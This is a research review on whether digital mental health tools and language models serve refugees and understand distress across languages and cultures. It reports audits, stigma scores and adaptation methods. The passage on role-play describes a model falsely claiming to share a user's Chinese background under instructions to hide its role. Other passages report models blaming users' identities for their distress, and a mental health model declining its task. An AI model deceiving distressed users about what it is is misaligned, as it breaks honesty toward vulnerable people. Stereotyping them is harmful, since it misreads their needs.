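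Syrians living in rich countries can also benefit. In the Netherlands, Problem Management Plus with an in-person helper reduced distress by 0.41 standard deviations at three months. The group version in Istanbul also had human helpers, but its benefit did not last. Human contact therefore improves the odds of a benefit but does not guarantee one, especially where people's main problems are money and documents. When Burchert and colleagues asked Syrians in Egypt what troubled them most, practical problems came first. People who named the war or the situation in Syria seemed more likely to finish the programme than those who named practical problems, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

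I think guidance explains more of the difference than cultural fit does, and circumstances and recruitment perhaps explain a similar share. I am only modestly confident in that ordering. A trial offering guided and unguided Step-by-Step to Syrians in the same country, recruited in the same way, would test it directly.

### The price of a helper

Developers drop the weekly contact with a helper to save money, which is reasonable when millions of people have no care. A helper with 20 hours of contact time a week can support 80 people at once if each gets 15 minutes. Over five weeks, each person needs 75 minutes of the helper's time, not counting training and supervision.

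If guidance raises the average benefit from 0.22 to 0.61, the Egyptian and Lebanese figures respectively, an unguided programme would have to reach almost three times as many people to do the same total good. That seems easy for an app that costs almost nothing per extra user, but the calculation is fairly sensitive to the lower figure. If the true benefit without guidance is 0.05, the programme must reach twelve times as many people, and if it is zero, no number is enough. The German and Swedish results are compatible with either. The calculation also leaves out the risk that someone who gets nothing from an app and concludes that psychological help is useless will not try anything else.

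A generative chatbot might change this trade-off. Like a helper on a 15-minute call, it can answer a question at once, ask how yesterday's exercise went and respond to a problem that the script doesn't cover. A far larger share of users stayed with Kai than with unguided apps for refugees, but Kai's users were students whom the researchers encouraged to write three times a week. It is unknown whether displaced people would also stay. The experience with Sui gives some reason for doubt, because people who thought their peer's messages came from a bot had little interest in answering them.

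## Do language models understand distress expressed in other languages and idioms?

A helper on a weekly call can ask a Syrian man what he means when he says that his heart is heavy, but a generative chatbot may never ask. It relies on the words he typed and the associations it learned in training between those words, his language and his country. Researchers have begun to test these associations with audits, in which they send a model thousands of controlled prompts and compare its answers with data from people. The audits don't involve distressed users, and most measure what a model associates with a culture, which is easier to test than whether it understands a person.

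### Depression symptoms by nationality

Many clinical studies report that depressed patients in East and South Asia emphasise bodily symptoms, while Western patients emphasise emotional ones. In one study, 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, against 13 per cent of white Australians. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models reproduce this pattern.

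The researchers told each model that it was, for example, a Japanese person with depression, and asked it to choose one, three or five of its symptoms from a list of 14 based on the DSM-5. Five were bodily, such as tiredness and poor sleep, and nine were psychological, such as low mood and guilt. Half of the prompts also told the model to pay close attention to its cultural background. The researchers used three "Eastern" nationalities (Japanese, Chinese and Indian) and three "Western" ones (American, Canadian and Australian), and ran every prompt 100 times.

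Their alignment score is the share of bodily symptoms chosen for Eastern personas minus the share chosen for Western ones:

$$A = P(\text{bodily} \mid \text{Eastern}) - P(\text{bodily} \mid \text{Western})$$

When GPT-4o had to choose one symptom and received the instruction about culture, it chose a bodily symptom 73 per cent of the time as an Eastern persona and 38 per cent as a Western one. Its score, the difference between these shares, was 0.35, in the direction the clinical studies predict. Without the instruction, the shares were 64 and 67 per cent, for a score of −0.03. A model whose answers did not depend on nationality would score zero.

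The 30 settings combined five models, three numbers of symptoms and two kinds of prompt. In English, only three settings matched the clinical pattern. GPT-4o scored 0.35 in one of them, and small Llama and Qwen models scored 0.08 and 0.04 in the other two.

The models chose tiredness, low mood and loss of interest for nearly everyone. Only tiredness is bodily, so a model that picks these three for every nationality has a bodily share of one third each time and scores zero. Gemma and Qwen did almost exactly this when they had to choose three symptoms. In English, the models almost never chose suicidal thoughts. Sakai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress the subject.

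It is less clear that the models should have matched the pattern. Kirmayer's review found that patients everywhere express distress through the body, and Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between East and West depends partly on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires. In one study they cite, Chinese patients reported low mood more often than Canadians did. A model with a high score might therefore have learned a stereotype, and a chatbot that responded as if every Chinese user would complain of tiredness would serve many of them badly.

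The more robust result is that the models gave much the same answers whichever nationality they were assigned, often even when the prompt told them to consider culture. When the researchers instead named a symptom and asked which of two nationalities was more likely to express it, the models favoured the same nationality for both bodily and psychological symptoms in 31 of 40 settings. The audit covered six nationalities, none from a country that large numbers of people are now fleeing, so it provides no evidence about Syrians, Sudanese or Afghans.

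### Identical material in English and Chinese

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the same content in different languages. They started with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma. One asks for agreement with the statement "I would find it difficult to trust someone with a mental illness."

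Each of the two models received seven stigma scores in each language. Thirteen of the 14 scores were higher in Chinese than in English, and the other was the same in both. The largest gap was on a scale about whether seeing a therapist would make one feel inadequate, where GPT-4o averaged 2.86 out of 5 in Chinese and 2.33 in English.

Some questions are about what "most people" believe, and higher answers to those could accurately describe attitudes in China, but the audit had no Chinese respondents to compare with. A model also has no colleagues or neighbours to avoid, so its questionnaire answers are an uncertain guide to how it would treat a user. The researchers asked each question 100 times at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so their significance tests exaggerate how much independent evidence they had.

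Tests of the models' decisions are more informative. In one, the models read conversations about a fictional person with mental health difficulties and had to spot stigmatising content. Qwen3 caught about 55% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 44% in Chinese, while GPT-4o caught about 47% and 43%. False alarms were rare in both languages.

In the other test, the models sorted social media posts into minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. Their accuracy hardly changed with language. GPT-4o was right 45 per cent of the time in English and 43 per cent in Chinese, and Qwen3 was right 45 and 42 per cent of the time. But both models underestimated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English, while Qwen3 underestimated 46 and 17. The downward shift was greatest for moderate and severe posts, where an underestimate matters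 most.

Chinese prompts also had a benefit, since GPT-4o overestimated the severity of 38 posts only when prompted in English and 19 only when prompted in Chinese. The models still misjudged severity more than half the time in both languages.

Xu and Hu translated the posts from English with software and checked the results. A second translation method gave errors in broadly the same direction, though of varying size. Using translated posts limits what the audit can show about idioms. Someone in despair in Chengdu might write nothing like a translated English post, so a model could handle the translation well and still fail to understand what that person wrote.

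### Guilt, pride and anger

Psychologists distinguish socially engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, which tie a person to others, from disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, which assert the individual. In a survey of 598 people, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while European Americans did the reverse. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave the same survey to six models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B.

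Six models each answered as an American, a Mexican and a Chilean, rating 12 emotions in four everyday situations from 1 to 6. The researchers ran each prompt 190 times, using Spanish for the Mexican and Chilean personas. Every model rated engaging emotions higher for all three nationalities. This matched the survey results for Latin Americans but not for European Americans, who presumably supplied far more of the models' training text. Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi also portrayed Americans as more expressive overall than Latin Americans, the opposite of what the survey found.

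The researchers suggest that human feedback trains chatbots to express warm, sociable emotions, and that this carries over into the characters they play. If so, the models may contain information about how Americans differ from Mexicans but still portray both as warm and sociable. Some evidence supports this. When the researchers asked directly which of two nationalities would express an emotion more strongly, four of the six models usually chose the Latin American one. Only Gemini corrected its portrayal of European Americans when it had to choose between engaging and disengaging emotions, and then only narrowly.

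The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The researchers measured this with the effective number of answers,

$$N = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers at each point on the scale. $N$ is 6 if the answers spread evenly over all six points and 1 if they are always the same. People scored between 4.9 and 5.3, depending on the country, and the models averaged between 2.8 and 3.3. A model's Mexican is thus one rather typical Mexican, repeated. Making the models' output more random did not reliably bring them closer to people. Nor would switching to another company's model be likely to help much, since the models' ratings correlated more closely with one another (0.72 on average) than with people's (0.47).

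### Does writing in one's own language help?

Studies of cultural values have found that models' answers are closer to a country's attitudes when the prompt is in that country's language. The audits conflict on whether this is also true for distress and emotion. When Sakai and colleagues repeated their test with Japanese, Chinese and Hindi prompts, the alignment score rose in 15 of the 30 settings, and the average change was close to zero. The score rose in all six settings for a small DeepSeek model and fell in all six for GPT-4o, the only large commercial model they tested. The table shows GPT-4o's results when it chose one symptom.

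| Language of the Eastern personas' prompts | Told to consider culture? | Bodily share, Eastern | Bodily share, Western | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Local language | No | 0.46 | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| English | Yes | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Local language | Yes | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models playing Mexican and Chilean personas matched a human survey better when they answered in English than in Spanish. Each model gained a point for every comparison that matched the survey and lost one for every comparison that came out reversed. Over eight comparisons, scores ranged from 1 to 4 in Spanish and from 2 to 6 in English, and every model scored higher in English. The researchers think the models may have learned more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish.

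There is a duller possible explanation. The American personas always answered in English, so in the Spanish version a difference between a Mexican and an American persona mixed nationality with language. If the two effects simply add up, then

$$\text{gap} = (p_{\text{Mexican}} - p_{\text{American}}) + (l_{\text{Spanish}} - l_{\text{English}})$$

where $p$ is the effect of the persona and $l$ the effect of the language. Suppose that a model rates emotions 0.3 points higher for Mexicans but 0.5 points lower whenever it answers in Spanish. The gap is then −0.2, and Mexicans look less expressive than Americans. With English prompts for both, the second bracket disappears and the gap is 0.3. The results fit this account, because the only comparisons that changed with the language were those between nationalities. Running the American persona in Spanish as well would show whether it is correct.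 Sakai and colleagues compared Eastern personas in local languages with Western personas in English, so the same doubt applies to the table.

Both audits also measure how well a model imitates an average person, which a user in distress doesn't need. Xu and Hu's test of severity is more relevant, and in it Chinese did worse than English for the most serious posts. But people can usually say more in their own language. Chamsine and Guidère's *Artificial intelligence for personalised listening* describes a trial of transcription and translation software with ten Syrian refugees in Lebanon, whose accounts contained more detail when they could speak their own dialect without adapting it for an interpreter. Refugees who switched to English to suit the model would probably lose more through missing detail than they gained from its better performance, unless their English were very good.

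### Should a model reproduce local stigma?

If Chinese prompts elicit more stigma because Chinese text contains more of it, the model in one sense reflects a culture accurately. Xu and Hu leave open whether such shifts are harmful unreliability, meaningful cultural variation or both.

Much depends on how the model uses what it has learned about stigma. Suppose a woman writes that she would like to see a psychiatrist but is afraid her husband's family will find out. A model that has learned how her in-laws might react can take her fear seriously and explain what a clinic keeps confidential, but one that has adopted their attitude might imply that the visit would be shameful. Both models could score high on a stigma questionnaire, but only the first reply would help her. The second might sound familiar, but it would not be culturally valid because it would not benefit her.

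Severity is harder to judge, because a community's own readers might find a post less alarming than outsiders do, and they might be right. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) criticises existing work for assuming a single standard of distress, and compares models' judgments with those of each online community and of outsiders who lack its context. Xu and Hu judged the Chinese answers against the labels of an English-language benchmark, so Chinese clinicians might agree with some of the "underestimates". It would be reckless to assume so for the severe posts, since missing a suicidal person does far more harm than overestimating the risk to someone who is sad.

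Matching a community's average attitude can also mean siding with some of its members against others. Relatives who blame a woman for having been raped may be typical of her town, but she belongs to that town as much as they do. Local people are the best judges of what her words mean, but whether a reply was good depends more on what happened to her afterwards.

### Arabic dialects, Dari, Tigrinya, Ukrainian and Rohingya

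English, Chinese and Spanish are among the languages with the most text for a model to learn from. Xu and Hu chose English and Chinese partly so that they could attribute differences to something other than a shortage of data. Many displaced people speak languages with much less text, which a model may simply fail to understand.

Arabic has plenty of text, but much of it is in the formal written language, which people don't speak at home. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 openly available models on general-knowledge questions in several dialects and found that performance varied substantially between dialects. The models were small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and larger models probably do better. Still, a model that struggles with factual questions in a dialect is unlikely to recognize subtle expressions of despair in it.

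Mental health software faces the same obstacle. *CARE* (2026), which trained a Google model on Hebrew counselling conversations, names the variety of dialects as one of two central challenges for Arabic and adds that recent research increasingly takes dialect into account. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025) tests models on mental illness in an Arabic context, motivated by the shortage of clinicians in countries such as Egypt and the use of social media posts to detect disorders. Such a test can show whether a model recognises depression in Arabic, but not whether it understands what a grieving farmer from Darfur means.

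Ukrainian has a large body of modern literature, journalism and online text for a model to learn from. Dari, spoken in Afghanistan, is close to the Persian of Iran, so a model can seem fluent in it while using Iranian words and assumptions. There is much less text in Tigrinya, the language of many Eritrean refugees and of people displaced by the war in Tigray. Rohingya is mainly a spoken language with several competing scripts, and many of its speakers cannot read, so they would need software that understands speech.

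Most Rohingya refugees live in Bangladesh, where the national language is Bengali. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) reports that language models perform clearly worse in languages such as Bengali than in English, and attributes the gap mainly to the scarcity of good clinical data outside English. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers and Rohingya has far fewer, so models are likely to perform even worse in Rohingya.

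Knowing a language and knowing its idioms are separate abilities, and a model may learn them from different sources. Much of the scholarship on *khyâl* or *kufungisisa* is in English. A model could therefore explain either idiom correctly to an American student but miss it in a message written in Khmer or Shona, where the writer would have no reason to define it.

### Refugees' own accounts

A few researchers have given models the words of displaced people, mostly from interviews. Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Enhancing Psychiatric Interviews*, used interviews of about two hours each with ten North Korean defectors living in South Korea, all of whom had reported post-traumatic symptoms. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist marked each passage that showed a symptom and named the symptom, using DSM-5 and ICD-11 definitions. The researchers then tested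 models on four of the interviews, in Korean.

GPT-4 Turbo roughly located the symptom in 73 of the 102 passages that contained one. It was worse at naming symptoms, with an accuracy of 0.64, which rose to 0.71 when it could consult the DSM-5 chapter on trauma. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reached 0.82 after further training on the other six interviews. This score somewhat overstates its ability, because many passages contained no symptom, and the retrained model did worst of all when the researchers counted only passages with symptoms.

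One defector said that people like her had learned to think that "anyone in black is someone who's out to get us". The experts marked this fear, which came from her past, as a symptom, but the model missed it. Another defector had felt trapped and wondered whether leaving North Korea had been a mistake. The retrained model labelled this ordinary regret about migration a negative change in mood, while the experts saw no symptom.

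The study measures the models' agreement with psychiatrists, and the researchers did not ask the defectors whether the labels fit. The experts also left out physical complaints they considered unrelated to a psychiatric symptom, which may have removed some idioms of distress before the test began. The researchers used GPT-4 to grade the models' summaries of the interviews, so the summaries' high marks are weak evidence of quality.

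Chamsine and Guidère studied people more like those who might use a chatbot. Two Syrian families in Tripoli, six adults and four teenagers, told their stories in dialect to PSYCHOLING, a program that transcribed and translated them and flagged possible signs of trauma. Its developers first built it to analyse accounts from people affected by natural disasters, and it does not run on a major company's model. Seven of the ten participants described their feelings through the body, with phrases such as "my heart is heavy". The researchers note that an attentive clinician would understand most of these phrases without help. The software was useful for collecting them across a long account.

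The program was less reliable with religious language. A woman from Idlib described what she had been through as a spiritual ordeal, and the program took some of her words as evidence of resilience when she was mainly expressing her faith. It also translated religious metaphors and references to fate too literally, and its speech recognition made errors with some accents. Human mediators, whom a refugee using a chatbot alone would not have, corrected these errors. One mediator also explained that a speaker's word for fear, *khawf*, meant a lasting fear in her dialect, not a passing worry.

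Guidère founded the organisation that ran the trial. The ten participants, from two families, are too few to show how often such errors happen. Two of them had reservations about the machine, because it intruded on the conversation or because they worried about where their words would go.

A model can also change the tone of an account by shortening it. ChatGPT rated the tone of ten oral histories by Palestinians who fled or were expelled in 1948, then rated its own summaries of them, which were about an eighth as long. Its ratings went from 28.7 to 19.5 per cent negative and from 26.3 to 31 per cent positive. One testimony went from 55 to 95 per cent neutral. No person rated the texts, so it is unclear which ratings were closer to what the speakers felt. But if a chatbot kept only a summary of earlier conversations, its record might make a user's grief seem milder than the user had described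 it.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are small or out of date. Apart from GPT-4o, Sakai and colleagues reported results only for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and a compressed version of DeepSeek R1. They also tried MentaLLaMA, a mental health model, but it gave advice to consult a professional instead of choosing symptoms. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has since released several generations of successors. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the three audits with the leading models of late 2026.

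Newer models are likely to know more about more languages, so they should make fewer errors out of ignorance. But the uniformly warm manner, the narrow range of answers and the stigma that comes with a language may persist, since developers could reproduce all three by training a more capable model in the same way.

Recent tests of mental health conversations provide little evidence on whether language models understand distress expressed in other languages and idioms. *HealthBench-Psych* (August 2026) found that the leading models' answers were too similar in quality to rank the models, although they differed in how often they refused. The clinicians who reviewed its conversations spoke English and relied on machine translation for 123 conversations in other languages, so they would have missed any idiom whose meaning was lost in translation. *DistressBench* (October 2026) covers only English,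 and its criteria for good referrals assume American services. Longer answers also tended to score higher on it, so it may favor models that give long answers to people who want short ones.

*VEILED-SH* (October 2026) comes closest to testing whether models understand idioms. It contains 10,003 messages that refer to suicide, self-harm or distress indirectly, through culturally specific idioms, euphemisms and allusions. It labels separately what the writer intends, what the message is meant to do and how a system should respond, and it judges replies by the standards of individual practitioners rather than an average across them. It tests five AI systems on 2,001 of the messages, chosen to include the rarer kinds. Each test consists of one message and one reply, so a system gets no credit for first asking what the person meant, as a good listener might.

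## Can a chatbot adapt to a user's culture without stereotyping them?

Language models tend to give much the same warm answer whichever nationality they are role-playing. Developers could try to correct this by telling the model more about the user, but the model may then stereotype them. For example, a chatbot told that a user comes from Somalia may respond as if to a typical Somali, even if the user is an atheist engineer who grew up in Nairobi.

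In 2024 Mahwish Aleem and two colleagues told ChatGPT to act as a multicultural therapist who builds rapport and shows cultural awareness, then gave it seven scenarios of distress set in Pakistan. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026) report in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques Adapted by AI* that ChatGPT soon returned to its default manner, validating feelings without exploring them, and that Aleem's team found its advice superficial. Seven scenarios and one early model are limited evidence, but they show why later researchers tried more than a single instruction.

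### Four prompts, 462 posts

Developers can change a model's replies in two main ways. Prompting means writing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. Fine-tuning means training the model further on selected example conversations, which alters the model itself.

For *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) built the CultureCare dataset to compare prompts. They collected 9,160 Reddit posts and kept 462 in which someone described distress tied to their culture (110 Arab, 141 Chinese, 119 German and 92 Jewish). People from each culture marked phrases that expressed distress and phrases that carried a cultural signal, such as a value or a social rule. In one example, the cultural signal is a remark by a 17-year-old from Sudan that stigma rules out therapy for his trouble with anger, though he writes that boxing might help.

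The baseline prompt told the model to reply as an ordinary Reddit user, and the researchers tested four additions to it:

- Role-play told the model to reply as a Reddit user from the writer's culture.
- Counselling principles gave it seven guidelines, based on a questionnaire for rating counsellors who work across cultures.
- Cultural details gave it the phrases that the annotators had marked, with their labels.
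- The combined prompt used all three.

OpenAI's o3-mini then rated the replies from 1 to 5. The cultural score averaged ratings for knowledge of the writer's culture, understanding of the political and social system around the writer, and awareness of the problem's cultural context. The emotional score averaged ratings for empathy and helpfulness. The replies came from three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

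| Prompt | Aya, cultural | Aya, emotional | Qwen, cultural | Qwen, emotional | Llama, cultural | Llama, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Reddit user | 3.37 | 4.58 | 3.12 | 4.15 | 3.24 | 4.00 |
| Role-play | 3.51 | 4.58 | 3.26 | 4.07 | 3.61 | 3.99 |
| Principles | 3.69 | 4.76 | 3.30 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 4.41 |
| Cultural details | 3.59 | 4.79 | 3.34 | 4.36 | 3.44 | 4.35 |
| All combined | 4.16 | 4.85 | 3.53 | 4.18 | 3.77 | 4.31 |

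Role-play alone raised the cultural score by 0.14 for Aya and 0.37 for Llama. The combined prompt raised it by 0.79 for Aya, 0.53 for Llama and 0.41 for Qwen. With Llama and Qwen, however, the combined prompt scored lower on emotional support than the principles alone, possibly because attention to culture reduced empathy.

The cultural gains are probably smaller than they look, because the judge scored replies on the same three things the guidelines told the model to do: demonstrate knowledge of the writer's culture, understand the political system's effect on the writer, and see the problem in its cultural context. The judge's instructions also gave culturally neutral support a 3 for context, even where a neutral reply might have been what the writer wanted.

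### What people from those cultures preferred

Liu and colleagues also had two raters from each culture compare replies to 30 posts per model. On cultural awareness, the combined prompt won in 8 of the 12 pairings of a model with a culture, the cultural details alone won in the other four, and role-play alone won in none.

The raters and the AI judge often agreed on the best prompt but not on the rest of the ranking. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. For cultural awareness, τ ranged from 1.00 (Qwen's replies to Arab posts) to −0.60 (Llama's replies to German posts), and it was negative for German posts with all three models. This disagreement makes the AI judge a doubtful guide to the quality of replies for Eritreans.

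Two clinical psychologists also rated the replies. They thought that 67 per cent of the models' replies showed an understanding of how culture might affect the writer, and that another 31 per cent partly did. They agreed that 80 per cent of the models' replies would not add to the writer's distress, against 28 per cent of the human ones. The human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments, which are a low standard for comparison. The psychologists gave the same answer about cultural understanding for only 57 per cent of the replies they both rated. They found the human comments more authentic, and worried that the models' habit of agreeing could lead them to miss a clinical warning sign.

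The best prompts would be hard to use in a real chatbot because a person from the writer's culture had spent about ten minutes marking up each post, and the combined prompt also named that culture. A chatbot would have to find the signals by itself, and it is unclear whether it can.

Role-play also led the models to pretend to share users' backgrounds. One adapted model wrote to someone whose parents did not believe in depression, "As a fellow Chinese person, I know depression isn't always understood in our culture." Its prompt included an instruction not to reveal its role. In another case, a Lebanese man wrote that his family had become more religious since he came out as gay, and the model told him about Muslim scholars who accept gay people. His post, as Liu and colleagues print it, doesn't name the religion, and many Lebanese are Christian.

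More elaborate prompts may do better. *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026) reports a method for a language with little training text, in which the model acts as a compassionate adviser, is given sample replies by psychologists and reviews its own draft. The method consistently outperformed conventional prompting, though an AI model again did much of the scoring.

### Hints about what a person believes

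Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) designed *CCBENCH* to test whether a model notices that a user has rejected the customs of their community, which CultureCare doesn't test. They invented 60 people, ten from each of six cultures, including Afghan and Burmese, and randomly decided which traditional values each one held. Two invented Afghans could therefore differ over whether to question a doctor. Each person had 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot that revealed their habits without naming their culture, and then asked 52 questions from real health forums.

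The researchers checked each reply against the person's preferences. The follow rate $F$ is how often a model accommodated a custom that the person kept, and the avoid rate $A$ is how often it respected the person's wish not to follow one. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{2FA}{F + A}$$

which is low if either rate is low. A model can't do well by treating everyone as traditional, or by treating nobody that way.

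GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 51.7 per cent and a follow rate of 6.5 per cent, for a score of 0.115. The avoid rate is not good evidence that the model avoids stereotyping, because it was already 47.3 per cent when the model had seen no earlier conversations. Its default advice leaves out most customs, which suits people who don't keep them. Even when the researchers told GPT-5.2 which customs the person kept, its follow rate reached only 22.2 per cent. Across the models, the average score was lowest for Afghan personas, at 0.088.

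GPT-5.2 also played the chatbot in the earlier conversations, wrote the checklists and graded the replies. Its grades matched those of two human annotators 64 and 62 per cent of the time, and the annotators matched each other 74 per cent of the time. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but the gap between following and avoiding is too wide for grading errors alone to explain.

### Having AI adapt a text in advance

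A model could also adapt fixed texts, which people can check before anyone in distress reads them. Demetry and two co-authors tested this with two Swedish CBT exercises, one on gradually facing fears and the other on noticing automatic thoughts. An AI system and a Syrian-born clinical psychologist each translated the exercises into Arabic and adapted them using the eight domains of Bernal's framework. The psychologist needed four and a half hours, including two for reviewing and proofreading.

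The researchers then had 128 Arabic speakers in Sweden, Denmark and Germany each read and rate two of the texts without knowing who had written them. Among the texts people read first, the AI versions averaged about 18.5 for cultural relevance on a scale from 5 to 25, and the psychologist's version averaged about 16.4. Among the texts they read second, the averages were 18.2 and 17.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of how acceptable the exercises were did not differ significantly for either the first or the second text.

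Most of the change between the two readings came from higher ratings for the psychologist's texts. Raters may have judged them more kindly once they had another text to compare, or the early gap may have been partly due to chance. Either way, Demetry and colleagues found that a first draft that takes minutes can please readers about as much as an expert's, which could make adaptation affordable for many more groups.

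The raters were not much like people in a camp, however. About three-quarters had a university degree, and about a third were born in Sweden, Denmark or Germany. The study did not select them for distress, so they judged the exercises as readers rather than patients. The eight acceptability questions also had low internal consistency (0.60, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.70), so that scale could easily have missed a difference. Only one psychologist represented human adapters. No one rated an unadapted Arabic translation, so the experiment can't show whether either adaptation was an improvement. Models also have far more text to learn from in Arabic than in Tigrinya or Rohingya.

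A conversation is harder to adapt to a user's culture than a text, because a chatbot has to adjust to one person as it goes and no one checks the result.

### Karabo, a chatbot based on Ubuntu

Fine-tuning can build a culture into every reply if there are suitable conversations to train on. *CARE* used real ones from a suicide-prevention chatline that serves Arabic and Hebrew speakers. Most communities have no such archive, so Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) made a substitute for South Africa in *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*. Ubuntu is an African philosophy in which people become fully themselves through their ties to others.

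The researchers started with 5,711 short exchanges from a collection of artificial CBT sessions. An older OpenAI model rewrote the counsellor's lines in five steps. It added Ubuntu ideas, simplified the English, replaced words such as "depression" with descriptions of bodily feelings, and added Bible verses to some replies and proverbs from a list of 100 to others. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the rewritten exchanges and named the chatbot Karabo.

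Karabo differs from the prompted models because its makers decided in advance what the user is like. Its instructions allow it to assume that the user is Christian, since the census shows that most South Africans are. This is a stereotype because it applies a majority's trait to an individual, and it would be wrong for every Muslim, Hindu or nonreligious user.

Three psychologists rated samples of the rewritten exchanges out of 5, giving the Ubuntu, plain-language and bodily wording 3.82, the proverbs 3.86 and the scripture 2.36. One said they would generally not bring religious remarks into psychological practice. Forane and her co-authors attribute the low score for scripture to Western secular norms. They may be right, but two of the psychologists worked in African psychology, and a therapist from any tradition might hesitate to quote scripture to someone whose beliefs they don't yet know.

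The adaptation was also less visible in conversation than in the training data. In one test case, an eldest child who supports the family says that prayer used to help but that God no longer seems to hear. Karabo replies that it sounds like a lot to carry, suggests talking to someone trusted, and later recommends balancing the family's needs with one's own. It doesn't respond to the remark about God, so even a user who raised religion got the standard chatbot reply. The researchers tested Karabo only on written cases like this one, and no real user has tried it.

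### What one sentence about identity does

Those methods try to make a model pay attention to culture. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) audited how models respond when a post mentions an identity without asking them to consider it. The researchers added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant," to the start of 1,307 English posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness, and left the rest of each post unchanged.

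Each post had 16 versions. Nine added a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant), four added a majority one (straight, cisgender, White or Christian), two added "student" or "teacher", and one left the post unchanged. Six models replied to every version. Another model judged whether each reply blamed the writer's distress on the identity when the post did not. One of the researchers checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 49.

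The models recognised suicide risk and supplied crisis numbers about equally often regardless of the writer's identity, but their explanations differed. On the self-harm posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed the writer's identity in 8.7 per cent of replies to marginalised writers and 0.3 per cent of replies to majority ones. The figures for Qwen 3.5 were 8.9 and 0.2 per cent. Three other models showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and Phi-4 mini almost never blamed the writer's identity.

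The models attributed distress to the writer's identity most often when the writer was an immigrant. Gemini did so for immigrants in 34 per cent of its replies to the self-harm posts, and Qwen in 20 per cent. Yet immigrants were the least likely to receive a resource meant for people like them. Fewer than 3 per cent of replies to them included one, compared with 15 to 28 per cent of replies to LGBTQ+ writers.

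One post came from a person recovering from surgery and worried about rent. The model's summary listed "financial worries" among the writer's troubles when the writer was White, but listed "your immigration status" instead when the writer was an immigrant.

Goel and colleagues call this compassionate othering, which means sympathy that explains a person's suffering by the group they belong to rather than by what they have said. The term comes from *Compassionate Othering* (Bauer, Wienke and Führer, 2024), which found the same habit in German medical students, so the models may have learned it from people. The researchers asked 124 students to finish a story about a 22-year-old man with stomach pain, and told 71 of them that he had fled to Germany a year earlier. When students decided that the pain had a psychological cause, they blamed flight, trauma and life as a refugee if they had been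 told he was a refugee, and stress at work or university if they had not. They wrote about the refugee more warmly, but gave him a diagnosis in only about half of the stories, compared with over 80 per cent for the other patient.

Someone who begins a message with "I'm an immigrant" usually has a reason to mention it, and a human reader might also guess that it matters. The guess might be right, since immigration status does cause a great deal of distress, and the researchers accept that an attribution the post doesn't support is not necessarily false. But when a model states a guess as fact, the writer is left to correct it, and a person with thoughts of suicide may just stop writing.

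A second set of instructions, which the researchers wrote with a clinician, told the models how to respond at three levels of concern. With these instructions, the share of replies that blamed identity fell to 0.3 per cent on the Reddit posts and 0.8 per cent on the self-harm posts. The models also mentioned identity less often in general, so they avoided the stereotype partly by returning to generic replies. The audit covered single English messages and used mostly American categories, of which "immigrant" was the closest to "refugee".

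### Asking, as clinicians are taught to

Psychiatrists have faced the same choice between ignoring a patient's culture and presuming to know it. Since the 1970s Kleinman has urged doctors to ask patients what they think is wrong, what caused it and what they fear. DSM-5 turned this advice into the Cultural Formulation Interview. *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview*, from a Norwegian hospital unit for adolescents, describes the interview's 16 core questions, its version for relatives and friends, and its 12 extra modules for particular groups or situations.

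A clinician using the Cultural Formulation Interview asks how patients would describe the problem to their family, what they and people close to them think is causing it, what has helped before and what help they want now. One question asks whether any part of the patient's background or identity makes a difference to the problem. The models in the audit answered that question themselves instead of asking the user.

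The best evidence on whether the interview changes anything comes from a trial in Stockholm. In *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice from implementing the DSM-5 cultural formulation interview*, Wallin, Galanti and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned new patients at clinics in a suburb with many migrants to the usual assessment, alone or with the interview, and analysed data from 256 people.

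| Diagnosis after assessment | With the interview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, all patients | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Depression, native language not Swedish | 42.1% | 26.1% |
| Anxiety disorder, all patients | 28.4% | 28.7% |
| Several diagnoses, native Swedish speakers | 11.4% | 29.4% |
| No definite diagnosis yet, all patients | 26.9% | 23.8% |

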